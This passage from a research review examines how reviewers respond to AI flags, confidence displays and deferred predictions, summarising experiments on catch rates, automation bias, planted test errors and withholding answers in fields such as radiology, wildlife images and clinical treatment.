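The direct remedy is to send reviewers some unflagged cases as well. If they check 500 of the 9,465 unflagged inputs at random, they should find about three of the 60 novel ones. A random check is therefore about a twelfth as likely to find a novel input as checking a flag. The main value of random checks is that they let the operator estimate how many novel inputs the detector missed, which the operator could not otherwise do. If 500 checks turn up three novel inputs, the estimate is about 57, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 165.

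Checking a sample is not enough to catch some kinds of error. In the advert study, reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI had found nothing wrong with the script. The system therefore asks reviewers every question about every advert, flagged or not.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how much checking unflagged cases could add in SNAP, a large public programme that helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the benefits if at least 6% of the money they pay out is in error. The simulation used real records of past errors and a hypothetical AI system that reads case files and flags discrepancies.

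Twenty-seven jurisdictions began at or above the limit. Reviewing the AI's flags brought 19 of them below it, and then checking cases without flags brought the total to 26. Checking unflagged cases matters because some errors don't show up in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

Reviewers did the extra checks on unflagged cases in order of estimated risk rather than at random, and could go as far as checking all of them. A random order would change how much checking was needed to reach the target, but not which jurisdictions could reach it.

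Reviewers in the simulation also checked only the item that the AI had flagged, so they could miss problems elsewhere in the same file. When they searched the whole of each flagged file, all 27 jurisdictions fell below the limit, though usually at a higher cost. Reviewers may therefore need a reminder to check the rest of a case when one part is flagged.

The simulation involved no real reviewers. It assumes that 80% of flags mark real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags and 50% of the errors in any part of an unflagged case that they check. These rates stay the same however many cases a person has already seen, so the simulation leaves out both the cry-wolf effect and complacency. The result therefore shows what checking unflagged cases could add if people remain attentive.

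### Planting known errors

An operator can test whether reviewers are attentive by planting known wrong answers among the unflagged cases, counting how many the reviewers correct, and removing any they miss before anyone acts on them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends this for people who oversee AI systems that write and test software. It also proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it.

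Planting errors lets an operator measure how often reviewers correct unflagged errors, the one number in the catch-rate table that the operator can't otherwise see. If reviewers correct five of 50 planted errors, that rate is about 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%. The range includes the earlier example's break-even point of 3.3%, so 50 planted errors would barely be enough to show whether the flags help.

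The operator also has to spread the planted errors over the working day. In the advert study, one reviewer working without AI findings marked product problems in 25% of scenes during the first 20 adverts, 21% during the next 20 and 12% during the last 20. A test only at the start of the session would have overstated how well the reviewer checked the later adverts.

A harder problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal this:

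ρ = (share of the model's own errors that the reviewer misses) / (share of planted errors that the reviewer misses)

If a reviewer misses 60% of planted errors but 90% of the model's own, ρ is 1.5, and the planted errors make the reviewer seem better at catching errors than they are. Ghanem expects ρ to be higher when people see the machine's answer before forming their own. To calculate ρ, someone has to find a sample of the model's own errors independently, which again requires carefully checking unflagged cases.

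Planting errors might also keep people alert by giving them something to find. Ghanem cites research in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. But the article only argues for such tests and doesn't report a trial of them.

### Grading the alarm

A novelty score contains more information than a yes-or-no flag, so a system can show reviewers how strong the evidence is. Zhou's baggage experiment compared a plain alarm, which displayed "Danger" or "Safe", with a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The table shows the expected number of each graded message per 100 bags when the aid was right 90% of the time.

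| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

The grades are informative, since the two uncertain messages cover 16 bags and contain five of the six items that "Danger" leaves out. But people did not benefit from them. When the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly. At 90%, people did worse with the graded alarm (d′ of 1.87) than with the plain alarm (about 2.8), and worse than the aid on its own (2.56). Each of these groups had only six people, so one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect.

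Other studies of graded alarms have mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a three-level alert. In their first experiment, the alert sped up responses when the steering task was easy but slowed them when steering was hard. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alarms helped only when the other task was hard. Grades may be more useful for ordering a review queue, because reviewers then don't have to interpret them.

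Graded alerts can also be mostly false when the base rate is low. Forbidden items were in 30% of the bags in Zhou's experiment. If they were in only 1%, and the aid were otherwise just as accurate, a "Danger" message would be right 16% of the time instead of 89%.

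## Do people correct more errors when a flag appears beside the model's answer?

People correct more of a model's errors when its doubtful answers carry a warning than when the model looks confident about everything. It is much less clear whether they do better than people who see no warnings. Few experiments make that comparison, and the two that come closest found no gain in accuracy. None of the experiments below compared how many errors people corrected on novel inputs with and without a real detector's flags.

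### Calibrated confidence against constant confidence

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues have run several versions of the cat-and-dog task. In one, *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024), 130 online participants each used one of two models. One model's confidence was high whether its answer was right or wrong, while the other's matched its accuracy more closely. People with the better-calibrated model did better at the task. Over time they also rated its performance more highly and became more willing to rely on it.

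*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) analysed what participants wrote after a label-checking task. In each of ten rounds, participants had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures, about three of which had a wrong label. They started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture whose final label was wrong. The better-calibrated model had been trained on outliers as well as cats and dogs, a form of outlier exposure. But the task used only pictures of cats and dogs, to isolate the effect of the confidence display, so the result is about errors on familiar inputs.

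The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. A green border on a wrong answer can falsely reassure people, which may be worse than showing no border. People with the overconfident model could have done badly because the green borders misled them, rather than because they lacked yellow ones.

Participants' written answers suggest that the yellow borders changed how they worked. Meyers and colleagues found that people with the better-calibrated model mentioned border colours more often, and mentioned checking every picture by hand about half as often. One participant kept losing bonus money until they decided to look only at the yellow borders. That strategy misses wrong answers with green borders, which this experiment included.

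### Accurate and inaccurate models

Harris and colleagues adapted their task from an earlier experiment in which 23 people each worked with four models. The table shows what people saw on each page of 15 pictures.

| Model | Wrong answers | Yellow borders |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate but unconfident | 1 | 5 |
| Inaccurate and unconfident | 5 | 5 |
| Inaccurate but confident | 5 | 1 |

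With the inaccurate but confident model, at least four of the five errors had a green border, and people finished with fewer correct labels than with any of the other three models. The effect of confidence on scores depended on accuracy. This interaction accounted for 12% of the variation in scores that was left after removing the separate effects of accuracy and confidence (partial eta squared = 0.12), which is a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb. For decision time, partial eta squared was only 0.01.

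The accurate but unconfident model raised at least four false alarms per page, yet people did about as well with it as with the accurate and confident one. False alarms tend to do the least harm when people can check them at a glance, as they could here.

A software fault slightly weakens the main result. In one of the five rounds with the inaccurate but confident model, participants got no credit for two pictures even if they corrected them. They could have lost credit for at most two of 75 pictures this way, but the fault lowered scores in the condition that had the worst scores.

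Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) also had each participant work with models that varied in accuracy and confidence (*Are you sure about that?*). In most comparisons, people trusted the inaccurate but confident model less, did worse with it and took longer. The pattern therefore doesn't come only from the fault or from one small sample.

### When every error has a yellow border

In 2025, Harris and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters when flags mark every error. Half of the 130 participants saw errors only on pictures of small mammals, and the other half saw errors only on pictures of cats and dogs. Each person completed five rounds of 15 pictures, and the model gave five wrong answers per round.

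| Errors | Corrected, out of five | Catch rate | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mammals (novel) | 4.25 | 85% | 9.1 seconds |
| Cats and dogs (familiar) | 4.57 | 91% | 9.6 seconds |

Harris and colleagues had expected people to be faster and more accurate with the novel animals. People were faster but corrected fewer errors. Both effects are small, with a reported Cohen's d (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.29 for corrections and 0.20 for time. Dividing the differences by the published standard deviations gives about 0.32 and 0.13.

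One explanation Harris and colleagues offer is that the model marked every novel animal, so people became complacent and searched less carefully. This doesn't fit the design very well, because someone who ignored the green pictures and checked only the yellow, flagged ones could still have corrected every error. Complacency could explain the result only if it made people careless with the flagged pictures too.

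Harris and colleagues also warn that the difference, a third of a picture per round, is small enough to be spurious. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since a gap this large would arise in only about one in 1,000 such experiments if the kind of error had no effect. But the two groups also saw different pictures and had to make different corrections. A squirrel called "cat" needed the label "other", while a dog called "cat" needed the label "dog". Either the pictures or the corrections could account for the gap.

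Participants lost 25 cents of a $5 bonus for each wrong label and kept an average of $3.30, which means about seven wrong labels over the five rounds. About three of those were model errors they failed to correct. The other four or so appear to be right answers that they changed to wrong ones. On these figures, the average person corrected 22 of the model's 25 errors and added four new ones, raising accuracy from 67% to 91%.

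People shown the novel animals rated their understanding of the model slightly higher than the other group did (3.18 versus 2.85 out of 5). Several remarked that the model recognized cats and dogs but made mistakes on anything else, whereas people in the other group had to guess whether lighting, angle or breed caused the errors. But understanding the errors didn't make people more willing to rely on the model.

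The experiment can't show whether the yellow borders helped, because every participant saw them. People without borders might also have corrected 85% to 91% of the errors, in which case the flags added nothing. The borders ought to save time by narrowing the search to five pictures, since 18 seconds for 15 pictures is little more than a second each, but many participants checked the green pictures as well. One complained that having to check every box defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

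### Doctors and alerts on chest X-rays

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians a mock-up of a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and asked what they thought of its alerts. A few of the X-rays appeared to be of children, whom a model trained on adults may misjudge. On some of these, an alert warned that the image was unlike the training data.

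All four non-radiologists wanted this kind of alert, and three thought it improved how they used the system. Only one of the four radiologists agreed on either point. Radensky and colleagues suggest that radiologists find such alerts less useful because they depend less on the AI.

Four of the eight doctors said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. That is a good response if the suggestion is wrong, but the mock-up also showed the alert beside a correct suggestion. Another doctor called it a nuisance for an AI to be "making an excuse for itself", and yet another said the confidence figure was all they needed. The doctors mostly found a longer version of the alert, with examples of typical training images, unhelpful.

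Radensky and colleagues then tested accuracy with alerts for very high and very low confidence, which had been more popular with the radiologists than novelty alerts. They left out novelty alerts because they thought those needed more design work. Thirty-three radiologists rated 18 X-rays on a seven-point scale of suspicion, first alone and then with the AI's answer. The alert system was on for nine of the X-rays and off for the other nine. Each set of nine included four X-rays on which the AI's confidence was unusual, with one right and one wrong answer at high confidence and one right and one wrong answer at low confidence.

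The alert did not significantly change how far radiologists moved towards the correct rating in any of these four situations, and they did not significantly prefer the version with alerts.

The radiologists had little room to improve. Before they saw the AI's answer, they were already right, on average, about seven of the eight X-rays on which its confidence was unusual. The researchers had kept only X-rays on which five experts agreed, and those were probably the easy ones. Each radiologist also saw just one wrong low-confidence answer with an alert, for a total of 33. If one in eight of the radiologists' first ratings was wrong, the alert could have helped correct only about four initial mistakes.

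The version without alerts also showed the AI's confidence as a number, so the experiment tested whether highlighting an extreme value helps people who can already see it. It provides weak evidence about difficult X-rays and none about novelty alerts.

### Warning signs that people have to notice

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, chose tasks that people often get wrong. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from a real model. The researchers picked the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

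Half of the wrong recommendations had something visibly odd about them, though no alarm pointed it out. In the animal task, the model had given both options very low and nearly equal probabilities. In the crowd task, a photograph was dark, blurred or damaged. None of the correct recommendations had these signs, so people could have rejected every odd case without rejecting a correct recommendation.

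| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation that looked normal | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation with a warning sign | 28.4% | 40.6% |

People rejected wrong recommendations 10 to 13 percentage points more often when there was a warning sign. Each question had only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation meant giving the right answer. Even with a warning sign, people corrected only 28% of the wrong recommendations about animals. Participants who saw no recommendations correctly answered 58% of the questions for which the recommendation was wrong.

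Short videos explained the model's design, training data, accuracy and output for each question. People could see the odd probabilities in the explanation of the output. Watching the videos made people follow both right and wrong recommendations more often, and did not improve their accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. The higher rejection rate for odd animal cases is therefore hard to attribute to the probabilities. Perhaps the photographs that confused the model also looked less like its answer.

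Participants' knowledge may have affected how they responded to the probabilities. After watching the video that showed them, participants who had scored well on tests of mathematics and machine learning tended to reject the odd animal recommendations more often, while those with low mathematics scores tended to accept them more often. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that some people need to be told what a low probability means before it can work as a warning.

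The experiment overstates how much harm a model does overall. The real models were right 72% to 93% of the time on these tasks, so in ordinary use far fewer than half of their recommendations would be wrong. The more relevant finding for flags is that people rarely overruled the model's wrong answers, even though they could often have avoided those errors on their own.

### A novelty score for patients

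*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) is the only study in this group that showed people scores from real novelty detectors. It used three health models, for detecting skin lesions in photographs, abnormal breathing in sound recordings, and Parkinson's disease in motion sensor data. The models gave absurd results on novel inputs. The skin model, for example, labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion.

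The researchers used Mahalanobis distance and a second detector that detects unusual correlations between a network's features. They converted the novelty scores into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that 95% of familiar inputs scored at least 90. 192 online participants, recruited as ordinary consumers, each looked at 24 test results, half with the score and half without. They said how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

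High scores raised people's trust and low scores reduced it. The effect size (r, from 0 for no effect to a maximum of 1) was 0.39 for trust but 0.18 for willingness to make a decision. The effect on decisions was larger for images (0.23) than for motion data (0.13), perhaps because people could judge the images for themselves.

The participants had no errors to correct, the patients were imaginary, and nothing depended on the answers. People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that calibrating a model's probabilities alone did not bring people's decisions closer to its predictions. Adding an adjustment based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, did bring them closer, but people reported the same trust in the model with every method.

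A more serious problem for users is that the detector missed most lesion photographs from a different collection, on which the skin model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. In Park and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance flagged all the faces but only 10% of these photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The other 90% would get a confidence score of 90 or more on the researchers' scale, just as familiar photographs do, even though the model was wrong on about a quarter of the collection.

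High scores also affected trust more than low ones did (effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.32). The display could therefore do most harm on inputs that are only slightly novel, where the detector can miss the novelty and reassure people with a high score. A plain alarm that stays silent on familiar inputs might reassure people less than a score of 95 out of 100, but the experiment didn't test such an alarm.

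People may also learn from the scores what a model can handle. After seeing the results for each health model, participants looked at five new examples and picked those they expected to score highly. Their choices overlapped substantially with the correct ones, at 0.64 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People with this knowledge might take a better photograph before asking for a diagnosis.

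### Learning what a warning means

The value of a warning can also change with experience. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to interpret an AI's confidence when it was systematically misleading. In each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so confidence was the only useful clue.

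The AI was right half the time in every version. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| The AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People adapted to overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well, but found reversed confidence much harder to adapt to. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

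Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence c into v, the chance that a person thinks it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the gap between v and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). People began with b at about 0.6, so they treated 50% confidence as a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and they treated 50% confidence as a 13% chance.

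This suggests that reviewers can get used to a badly scaled score, as long as a high number means what they expect. A raw novelty score might confuse them, because a high number means the model is less reliable. Park and colleagues avoided this by giving high scores to familiar inputs.

Reviewers would probably learn more slowly than these participants did. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 50 cases contain only two or three errors, compared with 25 in the experiment. Reviewers would also get little feedback on cases without a flag.

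### How the designs compare

The table shows where the flags came from in each experiment, how reliable they were, and whether people also worked without them.

| Experiment | Source of the flags | Perfect? | Comparison without flags? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues | Trained models | No | No, the other model was always confident | Task performance |
| Earlier four-model task, 23 people | Set by the researchers | Not for at least two models | No | Correct labels, time |
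| Capiola and colleagues | Models of varying confidence | Varied | No | Performance, time, trust |
| Harris and colleagues | Set by the researchers | Flagged every error | No | Errors corrected, time |
| Radensky and colleagues, radiologists | A real model's confidence, on selected X-rays | No | Yes, but the confidence figure stayed visible | Change in rating |
| Suresh and colleagues | No alarm, only visible warning signs | Present on half of the errors | Yes, with and without extra information | Right answers |
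| Park and colleagues | Real novelty detectors | No, weak on near novelty | Yes | Stated trust and willingness to act |
| Li and Steyvers | Computer-generated confidence | No, but up to 97% accurate | No | Judging whether the AI was right |

The Air Force experiments come closest to measuring the share of errors people catch, but they lack a comparison group that saw no borders. The experiments that had a comparison group either didn't use novelty flags or didn't involve correcting anything.

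Filling the gap would not take a very large experiment. Harris and colleagues had about 65 people in each group, and their results varied little. A third group of the same size, shown no borders, would probably have revealed any effect of five percentage points or more on the catch rate. A fourth group could have seen borders from a real detector, with its misses and false alarms, on the same mixture of pets and squirrels.

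## Do people decide better when the model withholds its answer?

People tend to decide better when a system withholds a wrong answer than when it shows one, but they don't always do as well as without a model. In an experiment with wildlife pictures, telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate. In an experiment with clinicians, a similar notice led to more missed treatments. Neither experiment used a novelty detector to choose the cases.

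### The assumption behind simulated deferral

Researchers usually estimate the benefits of deferral from old records. They take the answers that people gave when working alone, add the model's answers to the same cases, and calculate

team accuracy = (1 − r) × (model's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + r × (people's accuracy on the deferred cases)

where r is the share of cases deferred. People's accuracy comes from the records, so the calculation assumes that a person handed a deferred case performs as they would with no model present. The breast-screening results for CoDoC depend on this assumption, and so does learning to defer when it uses such records.

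Overall team accuracy is a poor test of the assumption. In the camera-trap system that Bondi and colleagues built, the models deferred about 1% of pictures. They classified 97.8% of the pictures they kept correctly, but only 57.7% of the ones they deferred. If people's accuracy on the deferred pictures were ten points lower than the records suggest, team accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. An organisation could predict team accuracy almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how accurate people are on the cases they review.

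### Four messages about wildlife pictures

Bondi and colleagues asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 deferred pictures contained an animal. Half of the pictures did, and the models had labelled half of the pictures correctly, so guessing and copying the models would each give 50% accuracy. Participants first read about the AI system and practised on ten examples, nine of which the model had labelled correctly. They then judged 20 pictures under each of four headings.

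| Heading, for a picture the model labelled empty | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture number only | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 57% |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |

The bottom two figures follow from the averages in the paper. Mentioning the deferral raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. Showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. People were most accurate when the message mentioned the deferral and left out the prediction.

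Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder. But participants knew only that a model was involved, not that it had deferred on every picture. They may have assumed that the model had found the pictures without a notice easy, and so may have taken less care with them. In that case, the notice would help less at a real review desk, where every picture is deferred and carries the notice. However, in the experiment with 196 people that Hemmer and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-AI Collaboration*, delegation by an AI model improved performance whether or not people knew about it.

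### Shared errors

The harm from showing predictions came from the pictures that the models got wrong. When people saw only the prediction, they got 41.9% of those pictures right, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. On pictures that the models got right, showing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points compared with showing no message.

When people disagreed with the model, seeing its prediction seems to have changed their answers about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Without a message, about 34% of their answers disagreed with the model when it was right, and showing the prediction reversed about 15% of those. When the model was wrong, about 51% of their answers disagreed with it, and showing the prediction reversed about 17% of those. Wrong predictions did more damage because people had disagreed with them more often to begin with.

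People and models found the same pictures hard. Without seeing a prediction, people were right about 66.3% of the pictures that the models got right and 50.5% of those that the models got wrong, which is no better than guessing. This limits what deferral can achieve, whatever message the reviewer sees, because a reviewer who can't see a distant zebra that the model missed will not correct the mistake.

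The same figures give a rough rule for when to show the prediction. If s is the share of deferred predictions that are right, showing them helps when

s × 5.1 > (1 − s) × 8.7

The break-even point is 63% model accuracy on the deferred cases. In practice, the models were right on 57.7% of the pictures they deferred, so hiding the prediction would still be slightly better. Showing it can be better when a novelty alarm raises many false flags. In the earlier example of 535 flags, of which 40 were for novel inputs, the model was right on 74% of the flagged cases.

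The break-even point will vary from task to task, partly because people follow a model more when they are unsure. Showing the prediction raised agreement with it by 11.6 points when people had little confidence in their own answers, and by 4.5 points when they had more. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets or for experts. They also gave the survey to two experts who worked with these pictures. The notice of deferral helped both, but it interacted slightly differently with the prediction.

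### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, tested deferral with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read the records of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so for every patient the clinician decided separately whether to treat each of the three.

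The clinicians had no AI help with their first three patients. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to replace. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions for the 45 patients in the study, and about one in ten of those 28 was correct. The table covers decisions about these 28.

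| | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the predictions reduced needless treatments to the level of clinicians working alone, clearly fewer than when clinicians saw the predictions. It did not reduce missed treatments. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, 42 would go without it when the model withheld its prediction, compared with 31 when clinicians worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this condition a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

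The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had chosen as their main outcome before collecting data, recovered almost completely. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Tiredness alone is unlikely to have caused the rise in missed treatments, though, because clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases when they could see the model's mostly correct predictions.

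On the 107 predictions the system never withheld, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw every prediction, and 83% when the system withheld some others. Combining these figures with those in the table, weighted by the number of predictions, gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every prediction shown, and 77% with some withheld. Withholding some predictions can therefore raise overall accuracy while increasing one dangerous kind of error.

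### Why did clinicians miss more treatments?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that clinicians may have read a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. If the model reports "likely" for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a clinician could easily conclude that it found no pneumonia. To prevent this, the researchers had clinicians in the deferral group confirm, before continuing, that the model might or might not consider the condition present and that they should judge for themselves. But clinicians may have forgotten this several patients later.

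The other suggested cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. On this account, clinicians who see a score for heart failure but none for pneumonia think of heart failure more readily. An experiment could separate the two causes by withholding all three scores. Missed treatments should still rise if clinicians treat a deferral as a "no", but not if visible scores for other conditions distract them.

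Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% when they worked alone to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. This comparison was exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so something other than experience with AI could explain the smaller rise.

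### How the two results fit together

In both experiments, wrong predictions misled people, lowering their accuracy by about nine points on the wildlife pictures and 12 points on the treatment decisions. The results differ on whether telling people that the model has deferred is better or worse than giving them no model.

One reason may be that the wildlife task had a single question. When the model withheld its answer, there was no other prediction on the screen to distract people, and they were unlikely to read "deferred" as "no animal". The clinicians, by contrast, had to combine visible predictions with missing ones. The baselines also differed, because the clinicians worked alone before they had heard of the model, whereas people who saw a wildlife picture without a message already knew that a model was part of the task.

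Measuring only overall accuracy could also hide a similar effect. If people told of a deferral missed more animals but reported fewer that weren't there, accuracy might not change. The clinicians' diagnoses showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was 62% with deferral and 63% without a model, but missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false ones fell from 28% to 21%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an operator who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice such a shift.

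Neither result transfers directly to an out-of-distribution detector. Bondi and colleagues deferred pictures whose model scores fell in an uncertain range, and Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold using the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. A real detector would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones, so the clinical figures are probably a favourable estimate of what withholding can do.

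### Predicting when an answer will help

Instead of hiding every doubtful answer, a system could estimate whether showing it would help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing the model's output for a case x as

V(x) = (chance that a person errs without it) − (chance that a person errs with it)

The best policy provably shows the output only where V is positive, starting with the highest values if there is a limit on how often it may do so. The system learns both chances from records of people who worked with and without the output.

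In a test on fraudulent and legitimate emails, people were right 79% of the time without the model's answer and 76% with it. A learned policy for when to show answers reached 81% by showing them on at most 30% of the emails. A policy that showed answers on the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, which doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer will help. Withholding did worse on noisy photographs, where the output was a short list of likely categories. Showing the list every time raised accuracy from 77% to 85%.

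They then compared the learned policy with letting people request the output themselves, in two experiments with 545 participants in total. The policy did better on photographs (80% against 77%) and about equally well on emails (82% against 83%). On emails, people followed the model's answer 96% of the time when they had asked to see it, but 85% of the time when the system chose to show it. So a button that reveals the answer on request would not remove the answer's influence, and might increase it.

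A novelty score can't replace V because it doesn't measure how people respond to the model's answer. But V, like the estimates behind other deferral rules, is based on past cases, so it may be wrong for an input unlike those cases, such as a squirrel.

### Other effects of deferring

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral rules tend to send people the kinds of cases that were rare in training. When the researchers made one type of galaxy rarer in a model's training data, that type's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90% under one rule.

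One experiment tested how the mix of images sent for review affects reviewers' accuracy. In it, 226 people sorted 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, after being told that the model had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker". Some people received an even mix, and others received a pile in which 90% of the images were of one type. People were right about 75% of the images in the even mix, but only 65% or 66% in the lopsided piles. They did worse on whichever type was common. For example, they recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. The main test found no significant effect of the mix, but it gave equal weight to both types of galaxy, so better results on the rare type offset worse results on the common one.

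Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do when five multiple-choice answers in a row are "B". In the lopsided piles, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because when 90% of the images are smooth, a switch to "non-smooth" is more likely to be wrong anyway. If the explanation is right, a detector that keeps flagging the same kind of input could make reviewers worse at judging it.

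Withholding some answers can also change how people treat the answers they still get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on financial decisions in which one version of an AI adviser always gave a recommendation and the other sometimes displayed "No advice available". Both versions then gave advice on two final decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53% accepted this later advice if the adviser had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it never had. Among the other 340, the rates were 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

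The system withheld advice at random, although the instructions described it as giving advice when this was likely to be useful. The change in behaviour therefore came from the experience and the explanation rather than from better advice. Accepting advice also did not always mean correcting an error, because each problem had two equally good options and people who switched from one to the other counted as accepting advice.

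### A classifier that asks for help

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adjusts how often it requests help. Participants saw a photograph with the message "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance" and had five seconds to decide whether to label it themselves. The model's label and confidence appeared only after the team's answer was final, so they couldn't influence the person's choice of label.

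At the start, the system sent a help request when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five points when the person ignored a request and rose by five when they stepped in without one. Each participant worked with two versions of the system, both with a classifier that was right 80% of the time. One version used softmax confidence, and the other used a second network trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones.

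| Per 50 photographs, first round | Softmax confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.4 |
| Times the person took over needlessly | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The model made about ten errors in each set, so the catch rate was roughly 53% with softmax confidence and 76% with trained confidence. Better-targeted requests helped people both intervene when needed and stay out otherwise. A second round, which used a small network to determine when to ask, gave similar results.

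Each round had only eight participants, all engineers or scientists at the company that developed the system and has applied for a patent on it. Both versions adapted their requests, so the experiment measured the benefit of a better confidence score, not the benefit of adapting. The photographs clearly showed known categories, so it is unknown how well the trained confidence score would work on something outside those categories, such as a squirrel.

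The adjustment rule could be dangerous in a longer task because it responds to what people do, regardless of whether they are right. A tired reviewer who ignores five requests in a row would lower the threshold from 50% to 25%, and the system would then send fewer requests just when the reviewer was missing more errors. An operator could prevent this by setting a minimum threshold, or by changing the threshold only after checking whether the ignored requests were justified.

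### What to tell the reviewer

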